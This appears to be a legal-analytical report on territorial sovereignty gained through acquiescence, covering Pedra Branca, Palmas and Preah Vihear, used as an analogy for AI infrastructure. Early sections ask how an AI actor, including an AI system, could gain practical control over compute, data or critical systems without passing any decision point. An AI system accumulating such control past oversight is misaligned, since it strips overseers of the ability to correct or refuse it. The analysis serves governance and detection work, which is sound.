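# Can control over AI infrastructure pass without a decision? The analogy with sovereignty acquired by acquiescence

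## Sovereignty, permission and the question about AI

In 1844 the rulers of Johor, a sultanate on the Malay Peninsula, agreed to let the British build a lighthouse on their territory. The British built it on Pedra Branca, an island that belonged to Johor. In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that sovereignty over the island had passed to Singapore, Britain's successor there, by 1980, although nobody had signed a transfer.

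The rules behind that result belong to the law of territory, the part of international law that determines which state a piece of land belongs to. They may have a parallel in artificial intelligence. Governments and firms let AI companies run computers for them, hold their data and operate systems they depend on, and these permissions can grow. Could control pass in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should? Stating the question precisely requires some legal vocabulary.

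### Sovereignty, title and limited rights

Territorial sovereignty is a state's full and exclusive legal authority over a territory, including the power to give the territory away. The classic account comes from Max Huber, the sole arbitrator in a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over Palmas, an isolated island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. In the award (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928), Huber equated sovereignty with independence, meaning the right to carry out the functions of a state in a given place and to keep every other state from doing so. Huber also held that a sovereign must protect the rights of other states and their nationals on its land, which it can hardly do without exercising authority there. Huber therefore refused to treat sovereignty as an abstract right that need not be exercised.

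A title is the act or fact that gives a state its legal right over a territory. Often a treaty, deed, statute or proclamation records the transfer of authority, and such a document is here called a formal instrument. Lawyers also use "title" for the proof of a right, and *Territory, Acquisition* (Kohen and Hébié, 2021) illustrates the difference with maps. A map annexed to a treaty of cession is part of the source of the right, but without the treaty the same map is only evidence. Its weight then depends on its accuracy and on who drew it.

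A state can hold title to territory without a treaty granting it, and a signed document does not always confer title. The International Court of Justice dealt with both situations in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025). Gabon relied on a convention with articles on cession and boundaries that, by Gabon's account, the two presidents had signed in 1974. The judges held that it was not a treaty in force. Neither state had ever carried it out, and neither had mentioned it in rounds of negotiation between 1979 and 2003 over the matters it was supposed to have settled. Equatorial Guinea had no treaty giving it the three small islands in dispute, but it won them because Spain, whose rights it inherited, had openly exercised authority there without challenge. There is also no land registry that records which state owns which territory. Crawford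 (2019), in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, observes that an unquestioned title rests on history, general recognition and the absence of any other claimant.

A state may hold a limited right to use or administer another state's land without being its sovereign, such as a lease, a pledge or a permission to build. For example, in 1819 the East India Company, the chartered company through which Britain then acted in the region, agreed to pay 8,000 Spanish dollars a year for as long as it kept a "factory", meaning a trading post, in the Sultan of Johor's dominions. Johor remained sovereign over the whole island of Singapore until 1824, when its rulers ceded the island to the Company "in full sovereignty and property". The International Court of Justice cited the two arrangements as evidence that people in the region knew the difference between a right to use land and sovereignty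 over it.

Ownership is also separate from sovereignty. Kohen and Hébié mention the Mundat Forest, which is French property under German sovereignty, so German law applies there.

### The five traditional ways of acquiring territory

Textbooks list five ways for a state to acquire territory, modelled on Roman law. Cession is the transfer of territory from one sovereign to another by a legal instrument, usually a treaty. Occupation is the taking of land that has no sovereign. Accretion is the growth of a territory through natural processes, as when a river deposits silt along one bank. Conquest is the taking of territory by force. Prescription, also called acquisitive prescription, is the gaining of another state's land through long, open and unchallenged possession as its sovereign.

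Cession and accretion are still valid ways to acquire territory, though Hernández, in *Territorial Change, Effects of*, considers accretion of little practical importance. Occupation is obsolete because almost no land without a sovereign remains. Conquest has been invalid since the United Nations Charter banned the use of force between states, although lawyers still judge an eighteenth-century conquest by the rules of its time.

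Prescription is the disputed one, and the one most like the lighthouse case. Kohen and Hébié object that neither the passage of time nor possession explains why the owner should lose. Under domestic law, a squatter acquires a field after a fixed period and with the help of a judge or registrar, but international law has no fixed period and no registrar. They argue that the owner loses the land through its own conduct, by abandoning it or consenting to its loss. Crawford agrees that the real source of title is recognition or acquiescence, meaning silence that judges treat as consent because the circumstances called for an objection. States avoid pleading prescription because doing so concedes that the land used to belong to someone else.

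Crawford and Kohen were both counsel for Malaysia, which lost Pedra Branca, so they may not be entirely impartial in insisting on consent. But the judges who ruled against Malaysia largely agreed with them on this point. They wrote of tacit agreement and a failure to respond, and did not base their decision on prescription. In an earlier dispute between Botswana and Namibia, both sides accepted prescription as a doctrine. The Court found that Namibia had not met the conditions it had itself proposed, and did not decide whether the doctrine exists.

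Huber had been more generous to the possessor, writing that a continuous and peaceful display of sovereignty is "as good as a title". The Court used similar reasoning in 2025, when it awarded the three islands to Equatorial Guinea based on Spain's unchallenged authority. Judge Yusuf voted with the majority but objected that this reasoning relied on acquisitive prescription and on colonial legal ideas that the Court should have dropped long ago.

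Crawford would go further and drop the whole list, calling the idea of "modes" of acquisition "unsound in principle" because tribunals compare what the rival states have done, and the outcome often fits no single heading. The list also leaves out the creation of new states, which is how most territory has changed hands since 1945 and which Hernández adds as a sixth mode. The list still helps show what each kind of change requires of the state that loses land. Cession requires that state to act. Conquest happens against its will but with its knowledge. Accretion and prescription can run to completion while it does nothing.

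### Governing a place without being able to give it away

A state can have complete control of a territory without being its sovereign. Kohen and Hébié distinguish a title of sovereignty from a title of administration by whether the holder can dispose of the land. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave states certain territories to administer under mandates, and the United Nations later set up a similar system of trusteeships. The administering states had real power, but only what the agreement conferred, and they could not cede the land. A military occupier is in a similar position, except that general rules of law, rather than an agreement, determine what it may do.

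What a state does as an administrator therefore does not count towards sovereignty, because it is not acting as sovereign. Crawford likewise holds that no amount of activity carried out with the recognised sovereign's consent can mature into sovereignty. On a strict reading, that rule should have kept Pedra Branca under Johor's sovereignty for as long as the British only ran the lighthouse. Singapore won because some of what it did went beyond running a lighthouse, and because Malaysia and its predecessors did not respond.

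Where one state holds title to a territory and another administers it, the title prevails. A chamber of the International Court of Justice held this in 1986 in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, and Kohen and Hébié treat it as the general rule. The land boundary in the 2025 case shows that even extensive practical control may not displace title. A treaty of 1900 between France and Spain allowed local commissioners to propose corrections to the line between their colonies, subject to approval by both governments. The commissioners proposed one in 1901. Spain then conducted censuses, administered schools and courts, and enforced its criminal law in towns on the French side of the treaty line. France protested several times and never approved the change, and the Court held that the boundary had not moved. The approval requirement did not entirely exclude tacit approval, since the judges considered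 whether the two governments had approved the proposal by their conduct. They found that the governments had not, partly because France had protested.

### Decision points, and three ways of lacking one

The approval that France withheld is an example of a decision point, where someone with the power to refuse must act before a change can go ahead. If that person stays silent, the change does not happen. Under the treaty of 1900, silence left the boundary where it was. The three islands were different because no step required Gabon's approval. In 1970 Equatorial Guinea issued a decree describing them as part of its national territory, and the United Nations circulated it to all member states, including Gabon. Gabon was free to protest, but the Court found no evidence that it did.

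A change can go through without a decision because no event occurs, because an event occurs but no rule applies to it, or because a rule applies but nobody uses it.

Territory can change hands without any single event when a river forms the boundary. If the river shifts gradually by depositing sediment, the boundary moves with it, but if the river suddenly breaks into a new bed, the boundary stays in the old one. A state can therefore gradually lose a field, a few centimetres a year, that it would have kept if the river had changed course overnight. Similarly, a hospital group could send a little more of its work each month to the same AI provider, under a contract that already allows it. After five years, the group could be unable to operate without that provider, with no specific date on which it became dependent.

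When a rule is missing, an identifiable event happens on a particular date, but nobody has to consent to it. Unlike a squatter, who must eventually face a judge or a registrar, a state that takes over foreign land faces neither. Suppose the hospital's provider installs an update that lets its AI system change patient records it could previously only read. The update has a version number and a release note, but if neither the law nor the contract requires anyone to approve it, the rule is missing. The same applies to a series of small purchases, each below the size that requires a review, because each purchase is an identifiable event that the rule does not cover.

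A rule is unused when it covers the event and gives someone the power to say no, but that person neither uses the power nor considers using it. Gabon in 1970 is close to this. So is a ministry that may cancel a contract every year but lets it renew unread, or a regulator that may open a review but never does. The reason could be ignorance or cost, or the ministry may no longer be able to afford to cancel. The problem is different when a minister reads the contract and signs it, because that is a decision, though possibly a bad one.

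These failures need different fixes. If a rule is missing, someone can write one. If a rule exists but goes unused, writing another may add nothing. A rule triggered by an event will never apply if there is no event, so somebody would have to measure the slow change itself.

### The question about AI

Suppose an AI actor starts with limited permission to use or run computing power, data or a critical system such as a power grid. The question is whether it can gain practical control of that resource or system without passing a decision point and, if so, which existing reviews, votes and thresholds would detect this. Practical control means the ability to decide how a resource or system is used, regardless of the contract or the law.

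"AI actor" can mean a company, a state or an AI system. A company can own data centres and sign contracts, but it cannot acquire sovereignty for itself. Under the law of territory, the acts of private persons create no title unless a state has authorised them or adopts them afterwards. In the Palmas case, Huber counted the acts of the Dutch East India Company as acts of the Netherlands, which had given the company public powers. A state can acquire sovereignty over land, but it gains no territory when its firms run the servers that hold another country's data. An AI system holds no title and signs no contracts in its own name, so it could have only practical control, and any legal claim would belong to the people or firms operating it. Who could refuse also depends on the actor. A customer or regulator could refuse a company, and another government could refuse a state. Those who could refuse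 an AI system include the company that built it, which may itself be the party losing control.

This report treats legal entitlement and practical control separately, because either can change without the other. On Pedra Branca, title came to match control because decades of conduct by one state and silence from the other changed who held the title. With AI, the entitlement might never move, even if control does. A ministry can keep an unquestioned right to dismiss its supplier and still be unable to pay pensions without that supplier. Ownership can also change while control stays the same, as when a buyer acquires a data centre and leaves the same people in charge of it. Evidence about contracts and ownership therefore does not settle who is in control, and evidence of dependence does not show that anyone has lost a right.

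The law of territory does not govern control over AI infrastructure, and none of its rules would give a company a government's database because the government had failed to object. The comparison is an analogy and has to be tested. The law of territory itself rests partly on an analogy, since lawyers modelled it on private rights in land. Hernández considers that borrowing apt in some respects, while Crawford thinks that on prescription it mostly causes confusion. Kohen and Hébié object that the doctrine was borrowed without the deadline and the judge that made it workable in private law. It may lose other parts if it is applied to computing and data. The part most likely to be lost is the owner whose silence counts as acquiescence, because for much AI infrastructure it is unclear who would have had to object.

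## When silence counts as consent to a change of sovereign

When a state acts on a neighbour's land and the neighbour's government says nothing, that government may agree, or it may be unaware, distracted or too weak to object. International judges need a way to tell these situations apart, because a state can lose territory by staying silent.

In a dispute between Canada and the United States over their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine, a chamber of the International Court of Justice (1984) described acquiescence as "tacit recognition manifested by unilateral conduct which the other party may interpret as consent". Later judgments repeat this definition. Because the test is how the other party may interpret the silence, a government can acquiesce without ever having decided to.

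The judges also quote a Latin maxim, *qui tacet consentire videtur si loqui debuisset ac potuisset*, which means that someone who keeps silent seems to consent if they should have spoken and could have. Most of the conditions for acquiescence define what "should" and "could" mean.

### Open acts as sovereign

The state that hopes to gain the land must act *à titre de souverain* (as sovereign), exercising authority in its own right and not with someone else's permission. Lawyers call the acts it offers as evidence *effectivités*. Kohen and Hébié give examples from all three branches of government. Malaysia won the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan by citing a bird reserve and rules on collecting turtle eggs. In a dispute between Britain and France over the Ecrehos, a group of islets near Jersey, the judges gave weight to more than a hundred years of jurisdiction there by a Jersey court. Building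 a lighthouse does not by itself show sovereignty, though judges have counted navigation aids as evidence of it on very small islands.

The effect of these acts depends on whether anyone already has title. If no one can show title, the acts may create it. If a title exists but its geographical extent is unclear, the acts help to interpret it. If another state holds the title, that title prevails unless that state acquiesced in losing it.

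The acts must also be open. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), Huber thought it practically impossible to govern an inhabited territory in secret for long.

### Knowledge, and an occasion to object

The owner must have known what was happening or have been in a position to know. Lawyers call the latter constructive knowledge. A government that could have found the facts cannot escape the consequences by not looking for them.

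It is less obvious whose knowledge counts. From 1964 Canada issued oil and gas permits for its side of a median line across Georges Bank, a fishing ground in the disputed area. In 1965 the US Bureau of Land Management wrote to ask where two of the permits lay. An official there named Hoffman then corresponded about the exact position of the median line without questioning whether it was the right boundary. Canada offered this as evidence of American consent. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because Hoffman was handling a technical matter and seemed unaware that the question of principle was still open.

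Thailand made a similar argument in the dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear, claiming that only minor officials had seen the crucial map. The argument failed, partly because ministers had also seen the map. The judges added that a government that shows such a document only to junior staff does so at its own risk. A government can lose territory by leaving its correspondence to junior officials, even though those officials have no power to cede territory by letter.

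A government does not have to respond to everything it knows about. According to Kohen and Hébié, the duty to react arises when another state makes a clear claim of sovereignty. In *Maritime Delimitation* (2021), a case between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice also considered it important whether the claimant had maintained its position consistently. Kenya argued that Somalia had accepted a sea boundary along a line of latitude by failing to answer two presidential proclamations, of 1979 and 2005, and a 2009 submission to a United Nations commission. Christoph Saake explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Straight Line Towards the Sea* (2021) that the argument failed because Kenya's own claim was inconsistent, so Somalia did not have to contest it. A Kenyan statute of 1972, still in force when the first proclamation was issued, referred to a median line instead, and the 2005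 proclamation and the 2009 submission mentioned a boundary agreement that the two countries had yet to make.

Somalia also argued that nobody could expect formal protests from a country in civil war without a functioning government. Kenya replied that Somalia had been represented at the United Nations throughout and had had a recognised government since 2000. This dispute is about the word "could" in the maxim, and it is hard to resolve because a state in collapse is also the most likely to miss what its neighbours are doing.

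The length of a state's silence matters, but judges have not set a fixed period. In a fisheries case between Britain and Norway, the court upheld Norway's method of drawing its limits at sea, which other states had generally tolerated for about seventy years. In the 1984 case between the United States and Canada, the United States had not objected to Canada's permits for about five years. The chamber called this silence imprudent and conceded that Canada might reasonably have hoped the United States would come to accept its position, but it refused to infer consent from conduct so brief and unclear.

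The standard of proof is high. Evidence of a tacit maritime boundary must be "compelling", and by 2021 the Court had found such a boundary in only one case, where the two states had already acknowledged it in a treaty. For land, the Pedra Branca judgment requires it to be clear and beyond doubt that sovereignty has passed. Saake expects that silence without any positive sign of acceptance will probably not be enough in future, on land or at sea. The 2025 judgment on Equatorial Guinea's islands does not clearly refute him, because the Court relied on Spain's open government of the islands as well as Gabon's silence.

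### What a protest does

A protest is a formal objection that stops silence from being read as consent. It is usually a diplomatic note, and one sentence can be enough. On 5 November 1969 the United States told Canada that it "cannot acquiesce in any Canadian authorization" of exploration on its part of the seabed at Georges Bank. After that, Canada could not count American silence as agreement.

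A state can object without mentioning its rival's claim. In August 2009, Somalia's prime minister wrote to the United Nations that the continental shelf between Somalia and Kenya had not yet been delimited. Kenya said this was not a protest and that Somalia first protested in 2014. But a government that calls a boundary unsettled can hardly have accepted it, and Saake lists Somalia's 2009 statements among the reasons the judges found no acquiescence. According to Kohen and Hébié, a state can also defeat a claim of acquiescence if its legislation continues to treat the land as part of its territory.

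A protest preserves a state's right to a territory even though it does not remove the occupier, so a state that has lost all control there can remain sovereign for as long as it keeps objecting. A single protest may not preserve the right forever, though. In 1666, when Spain withdrew from the Moluccas, in what is now eastern Indonesia, it formally reserved its sovereign rights there. It then made no recorded objection for more than two centuries, and the reservation did not save its claim to Palmas.

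### Palmas: authority that grew over two centuries

Spanish sailors probably sighted the island of Palmas in the sixteenth century. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States, and the boundaries drawn in the treaty included Palmas. When the American general Leonard Wood, then a provincial governor in the Philippines, landed there in January 1906, he was surprised to see a Dutch flag on the beach and another on the boat that came out to meet him.

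The Dutch case began with contracts that the Dutch East India Company made from 1677 onward with the princes of Sangi, a larger island to the south. The princes' realms included Palmas. Under these contracts of suzerainty, a prince kept his throne but held his land as a fief from the Company, his overlord. The 1677 contract already required the prince to keep out foreigners, Spaniards in particular. By 1885, later contracts also barred him from dealing directly with foreign powers and gave the Dutch colonial government jurisdiction over foreigners in his lands.

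The Company made these agreements on behalf of the Dutch state, under powers in its charter of 1602. Huber regarded them as facts about how the Dutch organised a colony internally, not as treaties under international law, and held that they could not bind Spain, which had no part in them. He therefore required proof of Dutch authority on Palmas itself.

That proof was thin. In 1700 islanders waved the Company's flag at passing Dutch ships. In 1701 the Company extended its criminal regulations for one of the princes' states to the island by name, reserving the death penalty to itself. A 1726 report mentions a decision about which prince ruled eighty people who had come from the island. After that, nothing in the evidence mentions the island specifically until 1825. When a senior Dutch official visited in 1895, the islanders told him that no European had ever been there.

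Dutch rule became more visible in the years just before 1898. A tax of one florin for each man over eighteen replaced an older tribute of mats and rice, and one tax table lists 88 taxpayers. In November 1896 an official handed the island's headman a Dutch coat of arms and explained what it meant.

The United States could not prove any act of Spanish government on Palmas, but it produced a missionary's 1895 letter about a local chief who had refused to let the commander of a Spanish warship force the Spanish flag on him. Huber thought the story, if true, hurt the American case, because the Spanish navy would have acted on the refusal or taken the matter up with the Dutch if it had believed the island was Spanish. Huber found no recorded protest against Dutch rule in the Sangi islands or their dependencies between Spain's reservation of 1666 and the American complaint of 1906.

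Huber did not think Dutch authority was legally defective because it had grown so quietly. He wrote that sovereignty can come about through a "slow evolution" in which a state gradually tightens its control, so the Dutch did not have to name the day on which theirs began. They also did not have to notify other powers, because only an explicit rule can make notification a condition, and the rule the powers had adopted in 1885 applied only to Africa. The Dutch had also governed in their own right and "not under a derived or precarious title". A precarious title is one that somebody else has granted and can take back, such as the title a state has when it begins running a lighthouse by permission.

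Huber required Dutch authority to have existed before 1898 for long enough that any power with a claim could, given local conditions, have discovered it. The Dutch did not have to notify rivals. But without a reasonable chance to find out, Spain's failure to object would be no evidence of whether it accepted Dutch rule. There is no fixed period, since the time required depends on how long a rival would take to notice, which is longer for a remote island than for a busy port. The absent claimant is responsible for looking, so it didn't matter that nobody had proved any Spanish official had heard of the 88 taxpayers, as long as one could have gone there and asked.

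Huber judged the situation as it stood in 1898. Lawyers call such a moment the critical date, after which new acts no longer improve a party's legal position. He excluded everything after 1906 and used events between 1898 and 1906 only as evidence of the situation before 1898.

Palmas is weaker support than its fame suggests for the idea that owners lose land by keeping quiet. Huber never found that Spain had owned the island, because sighting it had given Spain at most an incomplete claim. He did say that a long and peaceful display of authority may prevail even over a rival's complete title, but he did not need this to decide the case. He also counted silence against the absent claimant but not against the state governing the island. In February 1899 the United States sent the Netherlands its treaty with Spain, whose lines took in Palmas, and the Dutch raised no objection. Huber held that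 a state actually exercising sovereignty over a place cannot lose it merely by failing to respond to a treaty between two others.

### Preah Vihear: a map that nobody answered

Thailand lost the Preah Vihear case because it had not objected to a map that placed the temple in Cambodia. Its silence counted against it even though it said it had been in possession of the temple all along and had police there when Cambodia brought the case.

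In a 1904 treaty, Siam (now Thailand) and France, the protecting power in Cambodia, set the frontier along a watershed in the Dangrek mountains. Siam lacked the means to map the region and asked French officers to do it. They produced eleven maps, which reached the Siamese government in 1908, and one of these put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. The joint commission in charge of the frontier never approved that map because it had stopped functioning before the map was made. The International Court of Justice (1962) accepted that the map was not binding at first.

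The map became binding because of how Siam received it. The French distributed about 160 sets of the maps, fifty of them to the Siamese government. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French representative in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies of each map for the provincial governors. No one in the government objected. The judges held that the circumstances called for Siam to react within a reasonable period, and that it had acquiesced by not doing so. Thailand argued that it had misunderstood where the line ran, but the judges rejected this because anyone who looked at the map could see which side of the line the temple was on.

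Thailand had other occasions to object. In 1930 Damrong visited the temple, and a French official received him there with the French flag flying. "It demanded a reaction," the judges wrote. "Thailand did nothing." A Thai survey of 1934–35 found that the line on the map departed from the watershed, yet in 1937 the government's survey department printed a map with the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about several other stretches of the frontier but not this one. From 1949 France, and later Cambodia, sent a series of notes about Thai guards at the temple, and Thailand gave no substantive answer to any of them. Thailand did have a record of local administration, mostly by provincial officials, but the judges would not let that outweigh the consistent attitude of the central government.

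These silences can be dated. In 1908, a legal adviser in Bangkok could have told the foreign minister which document to object to, and the objection would have fitted on a page. An adviser in Madrid had no single document to object to, because a flag, a tax and a coat of arms appeared on Palmas over two centuries, and no Dutch official told Spain about any of them. Repeated silence mattered in the Temple case too, but the judges dated the acceptance to 1908–09 and treated the later silences only as confirmation.

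### Doctrines that resemble acquiescence

Tacit agreement is an unwritten agreement that judges infer from what both states have done, whereas acquiescence can rest on one state's silence. The International Court of Justice does not distinguish sharply between the two. In the Kenyan case, it drew on precedents about both to decide whether the two countries had a "shared understanding" of their boundary. Saake defends this approach on Völkerrechtsblog, arguing that a state's conduct usually mixes action with inaction and that judges learn more by looking at both.

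Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a position on which another state has relied to its detriment. The Gulf of Maine chamber observed that the same facts matter for estoppel and acquiescence, except that estoppel also requires detriment. Acquiescence means that the state accepted the claim, while estoppel means that it may no longer deny having done so. The Temple judgment contains both ideas. The judges found that Siam had accepted the map, and added that even if this were in doubt, Thailand could not deny it after enjoying a stable frontier for fifty years while France relied on its acceptance.

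A state can abandon its sovereignty whether or not another state is waiting to take over, but it can acquiesce only in another state's claim. In practice, the same silence may serve as evidence of both abandonment and acquiescence.

Twentieth-century scholars, among them Charles De Visscher, proposed the theory of historical consolidation to explain how title to territory can form gradually. They put less weight on the number of years than on a state's special interest in the territory and the general tolerance of other states. They based the theory on a remark in the Norwegian fisheries case, which was about waters, not land. In a later case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the International Court of Justice called the theory "highly controversial" and said that no territorial dispute had ever been decided on that basis.

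### Does time transfer title, or consent?

Acquisitive prescription and acquiescence overlap so much that they are hard to separate. Those who accept prescription treat the owner's silence as evidence that the possession was peaceful. Kohen and Hébié hold that only the owner's consent transfers title, so for them the possession matters because it gave the owner something to object to.

Huber offers the best argument for prescription, although he wrote of "so-called prescription" and preferred to speak of the display of authority. He argued that even domestic legal systems, whose courts can protect a right its holder never uses, limit property rights through prescription. International law has less reason to protect a sovereignty that exists only on paper, he argued, because it has no organisation above the states. He cited the United States Supreme Court, which in 1890 had accepted long possession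 as a source of title in a boundary dispute between Indiana and Kentucky. He thought long possession should count for at least as much between independent states as it does inside a federation with a full judicial system.

Kohen and Hébié draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference, because domestic prescription depends on a deadline and a judge, which international law lacks. States can set a deadline by treaty, but the only example Kohen and Hébié know of is the one Britain and Venezuela agreed on for their arbitration over the boundary of Guyana. They also argue from the modern rule against violating another state's territorial integrity. If possession began with a violation, only the owner's consent can cure the wrong, however long the possession continues.

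Some defenders of prescription come close to this position. The Chinese article *国际法中的默认及其在司法实践中的认定与效力*, on acquiescence in international law and how courts identify it, describes scholars who list the absence of protest over a reasonable period as one of the conditions of prescription. It also reports the view of Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a standard treatise on international law, that prescription is usually not an independent principle and is inseparable from acquiescence, estoppel and the effects of protest.

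How real the consent has to be remains in dispute. Kohen and Hébié allow for consent that judges construct from a state's conduct, and for knowledge that a state merely ought to have had. Together, these allow a government to "consent" to something that none of its officials noticed. The consent theory and the time theory then give the same answer in most cases, and calling the result consent is partly a courtesy to the state that lost the territory. The theories still diverge when an owner was unable to protest, as Somalia said it was, or never protested but kept legislating for the territory as its own. Such evidence matters more under a consent theory than under a pure time theory, because it suggests that the owner never agreed.

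The consent theory fits the later cases better than it fits Palmas, because the judges in those cases focused mostly on what the losing state did or failed to do. In Palmas, the Dutch won because of their own conduct, and Huber mentioned Spain's acquiescence only as a reason why Spain could no longer rely on an old treaty.

### Gradual transformation is not a separate mode

International law does not recognise "gradual transformation" as a way of acquiring territory. The phrase describes how the facts of a case may develop, but judges decide the case on other grounds, such as acquiescence, tacit agreement or the display of authority where nobody else has title. Historical consolidation came closest to making the gradual process itself a source of title, but the Court declined to adopt it.

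Huber's "slow evolution" describes how the facts developed. The Dutch still had to prove that by 1898 they were governing Palmas as sovereign, openly and without opposition. A state that starts with a limited right over foreign territory must likewise, at some stage, go beyond what it was permitted to do, in ways the owner can recognise as the acts of a sovereign. If this happens slowly, the owner may have great difficulty telling which act it should have protested against.

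## How permission to build a lighthouse became sovereignty: Pedra Branca

Pedra Branca is a granite island 137 metres long at the eastern entrance to the Singapore Strait, 24 nautical miles from Singapore and less than eight from the coast of Johor. Horsburgh lighthouse takes up most of it. The International Court of Justice ruled on who owns the island in its 2008 judgment, *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge*. The ruling is the closest precedent for permission growing into sovereignty, but it is an awkward one because the judges never decided whether the British had started with only permission to build the lighthouse.

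### Johor's title in 1844

The judges held that Johor was sovereign over Pedra Branca in 1844, when the British began preparing to build a lighthouse. They rejected Singapore's main argument, that the island had belonged to nobody until the British took possession of it between 1847 and 1851. *Passing of Sovereignty* (Tanaka, 2008) describes the evidence that convinced them, which included the Sultan of Johor's authority over the Orang Laut, the "people of the sea" who worked in these waters, and 1824 letters from the British Resident in Singapore. The judges also found no sign that anyone had ever made a rival claim to the islands in the strait.

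This should have helped Malaysia, Johor's successor, a great deal, because Singapore now needed evidence that Johor or Malaysia had given the island up.

### What the rulers of Johor agreed to

After James Horsburgh, who drew charts for the East India Company, died in 1836, merchants in Canton raised money for a lighthouse in his memory, which they wanted on Pedra Branca. But by November 1844, the British governor in Singapore, W. J. Butterworth, was planning to build on Peak Rock, a small island just off the Johor mainland. He wrote to the Sultan and to the Temenggong, a high official whose consent foreigners usually sought as well.

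Nobody has found Butterworth's letters, but translations of the two replies survive. The Sultan was "exceedingly pleased" with the plan. The Temenggong told the Company it could build near Point Romania, on the Johor coast, "or any spot deemed eligible", and added that "our dependence is wholly on the English Government". Three days later, Butterworth reported to the Government of India that the rulers had "willingly consented to cede" the rock free of charge. He never told the rulers that he had interpreted their replies as a cession.

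In 1846 the Admiralty in London backed Pedra Branca as the site, and the project moved there. There is no evidence that anyone in Singapore told Johor or thought it necessary to ask. Malaysia argued that the consent of 1844 already covered any suitable spot, and Singapore argued that the British had not believed Johor had any rights there. Experts for the two sides disagreed over whether a word in one of the governor's handwritten letters was "care" or "case". If it was "case", the letter might have meant that Johor's permission also covered the new site.

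The Court did not decipher the word. It wrote that the letters "could not be more inconclusive" and noted that Johor had made no provision for keeping its sovereignty or taking the land back. Without a written agreement, the judges could not say whether Johor had ceded land or only allowed a lighthouse, so the case would depend on what the two sides did afterwards.

Work on the island began in 1850, with up to fifty men. In May, Butterworth brought consuls, merchants and a lodge of freemasons to lay the foundation stone. Nobody from Johor attended, and nothing suggests that Butterworth had invited anyone from there. Nine days later the Temenggong arrived with thirty followers, stayed for two days and went fishing. There is no record of any other visit by a ruler of Johor. British officials still took Johor's rights nearby into account. That November, one advised against a support station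 on the mainland at Point Romania, partly because the land belonged to Johor and the British had "no legal jurisdiction" there.

The lighthouse went into service in October 1851. Nobody had proclaimed British sovereignty, and the Court drew no conclusion about sovereignty from the building works.

### The legal test

The judges then explained how Johor could have lost the island. International law requires no particular form for a transfer of sovereignty, so a tacit agreement or acquiescence would have been enough. The judges said that "silence may also speak", but only when the other state's conduct calls for a response. Because the stability of sovereignty is so important, the conduct must show "clearly and without any doubt" that sovereignty has passed, especially where a state would in effect be abandoning its own territory.

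Very little of what happened in the next hundred years met that test. The Court disregarded the upkeep of the lighthouse, the supervision of its staff and the collection of weather data, since any operator would do these things. It also gave little weight to the statutes that made the lighthouse government property, since a 1912 ordinance treated lighthouses on undoubtedly foreign soil in the same way. Malaysia's evidence that Johor had regulated fishing nearby in the 1860s was too vague to help its case. The British had occupied the island continuously for a century and Johor had stayed away, but the Court did not find that this had changed who was sovereign.

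### The letters of 1953

In June 1953 Singapore was working out the limits of its territorial waters, and its Colonial Secretary wrote to the British Adviser to the Sultan of Johor to ask whether any document showed that "the rock" had been leased, granted or ceded. He attached an extract from Butterworth's report of 1844. Someone had added "i.e. Pedra Branca" to the extract by hand, although Butterworth had been writing about Peak Rock.

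Johor's Acting State Secretary replied in September that "the Johore Government does not claim ownership of Pedra Branca". The letter contained no reasons and came with no documents.

Malaysia objected that ownership is different from sovereignty and that the official had no authority over external affairs, which Johor had handed to Britain in 1948. The Court read the reply as an answer about sovereignty because the inquiry concerned territorial waters, which depend on sovereignty. It rejected the objection about authority because Britain did not count as a foreign state in its dealings with Johor, and because answering a request for information was not an exercise of executive power.

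The Court treated the letter as evidence of what Johor believed. The letter showed that "as of 1953 Johor understood that it did not have sovereignty", and it gave Singapore no reason to doubt that Britain did. The Court rejected Singapore's arguments that the letter was a formal disclaimer of title and a binding undertaking. It also rejected estoppel, because Singapore could not point to anything it had done in reliance on the letter.

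In October the Colonial Secretary told the Attorney-General that on the strength of the reply "we can claim Pedra Branca". The Attorney-General agreed, but Singapore made no public claim. This did not surprise the judges. Officials in Singapore had concluded that the colony would gain little from redrawing its waters, and that its fishermen would suffer if its neighbours did the same.

### Which later acts counted

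Most of the acts that helped Singapore took place after 1953. The Court went through the later evidence item by item.

| What happened | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore investigated shipping accidents near the island in 1920, 1963 and 1979 | Significant support for Singapore | Singapore did this and Johor did not; Malaysia first protested in 2003 |
| Singapore controlled visits by Malaysian surveyors in 1974 and 1978 | Significant support for Singapore | The surveys concerned the surrounding waters and not just the lighthouse |
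| Singapore's navy installed a radio relay station in 1977 | An act as sovereign | It was inconsistent with any limit on what Singapore could do there |
| Singapore's port authority invited bids to enlarge the island in 1978 | Support for Singapore | The plan went beyond running a lighthouse, and the advertisement was public |
| Six official Malayan and Malaysian maps of 1962–75 put "Singapore" under the island's name | Support for Singapore | They indicated Malaysia's own official position |
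| Singapore flew its marine ensign at the lighthouse | Some weight | Malaysia had objected to the flag on another island but not to this one |
| Both countries' navies patrolled nearby | None | They had shared defence arrangements |
| A Malaysian navy chart of 1968 put the island in Malaysian waters | None | It was secret |
| Malaysia granted an oil concession in 1968 and extended its territorial sea in 1969 | None | Neither measure clearly covered the island |
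| Singapore left the island off its own published maps until 1995 | Much less than Malaysia's maps | Malaysia's maps were statements against its own interest |
| Singapore restricted entry to the island in 1991 | None | This came after the critical date and was a new kind of act |

The Court counted the plan to enlarge the island in Singapore's favour, although the plan was never carried out. Its reliance on the relay station is harder to justify. Singapore said it had brought in the equipment openly by helicopter, while Malaysia said it had learned of the station only from Singapore's written pleadings. The Court could not tell who was right but still counted the station. The station may be good evidence of how Singapore saw its own position, but if Malaysia did not know about the station, it could not have consented by silence.

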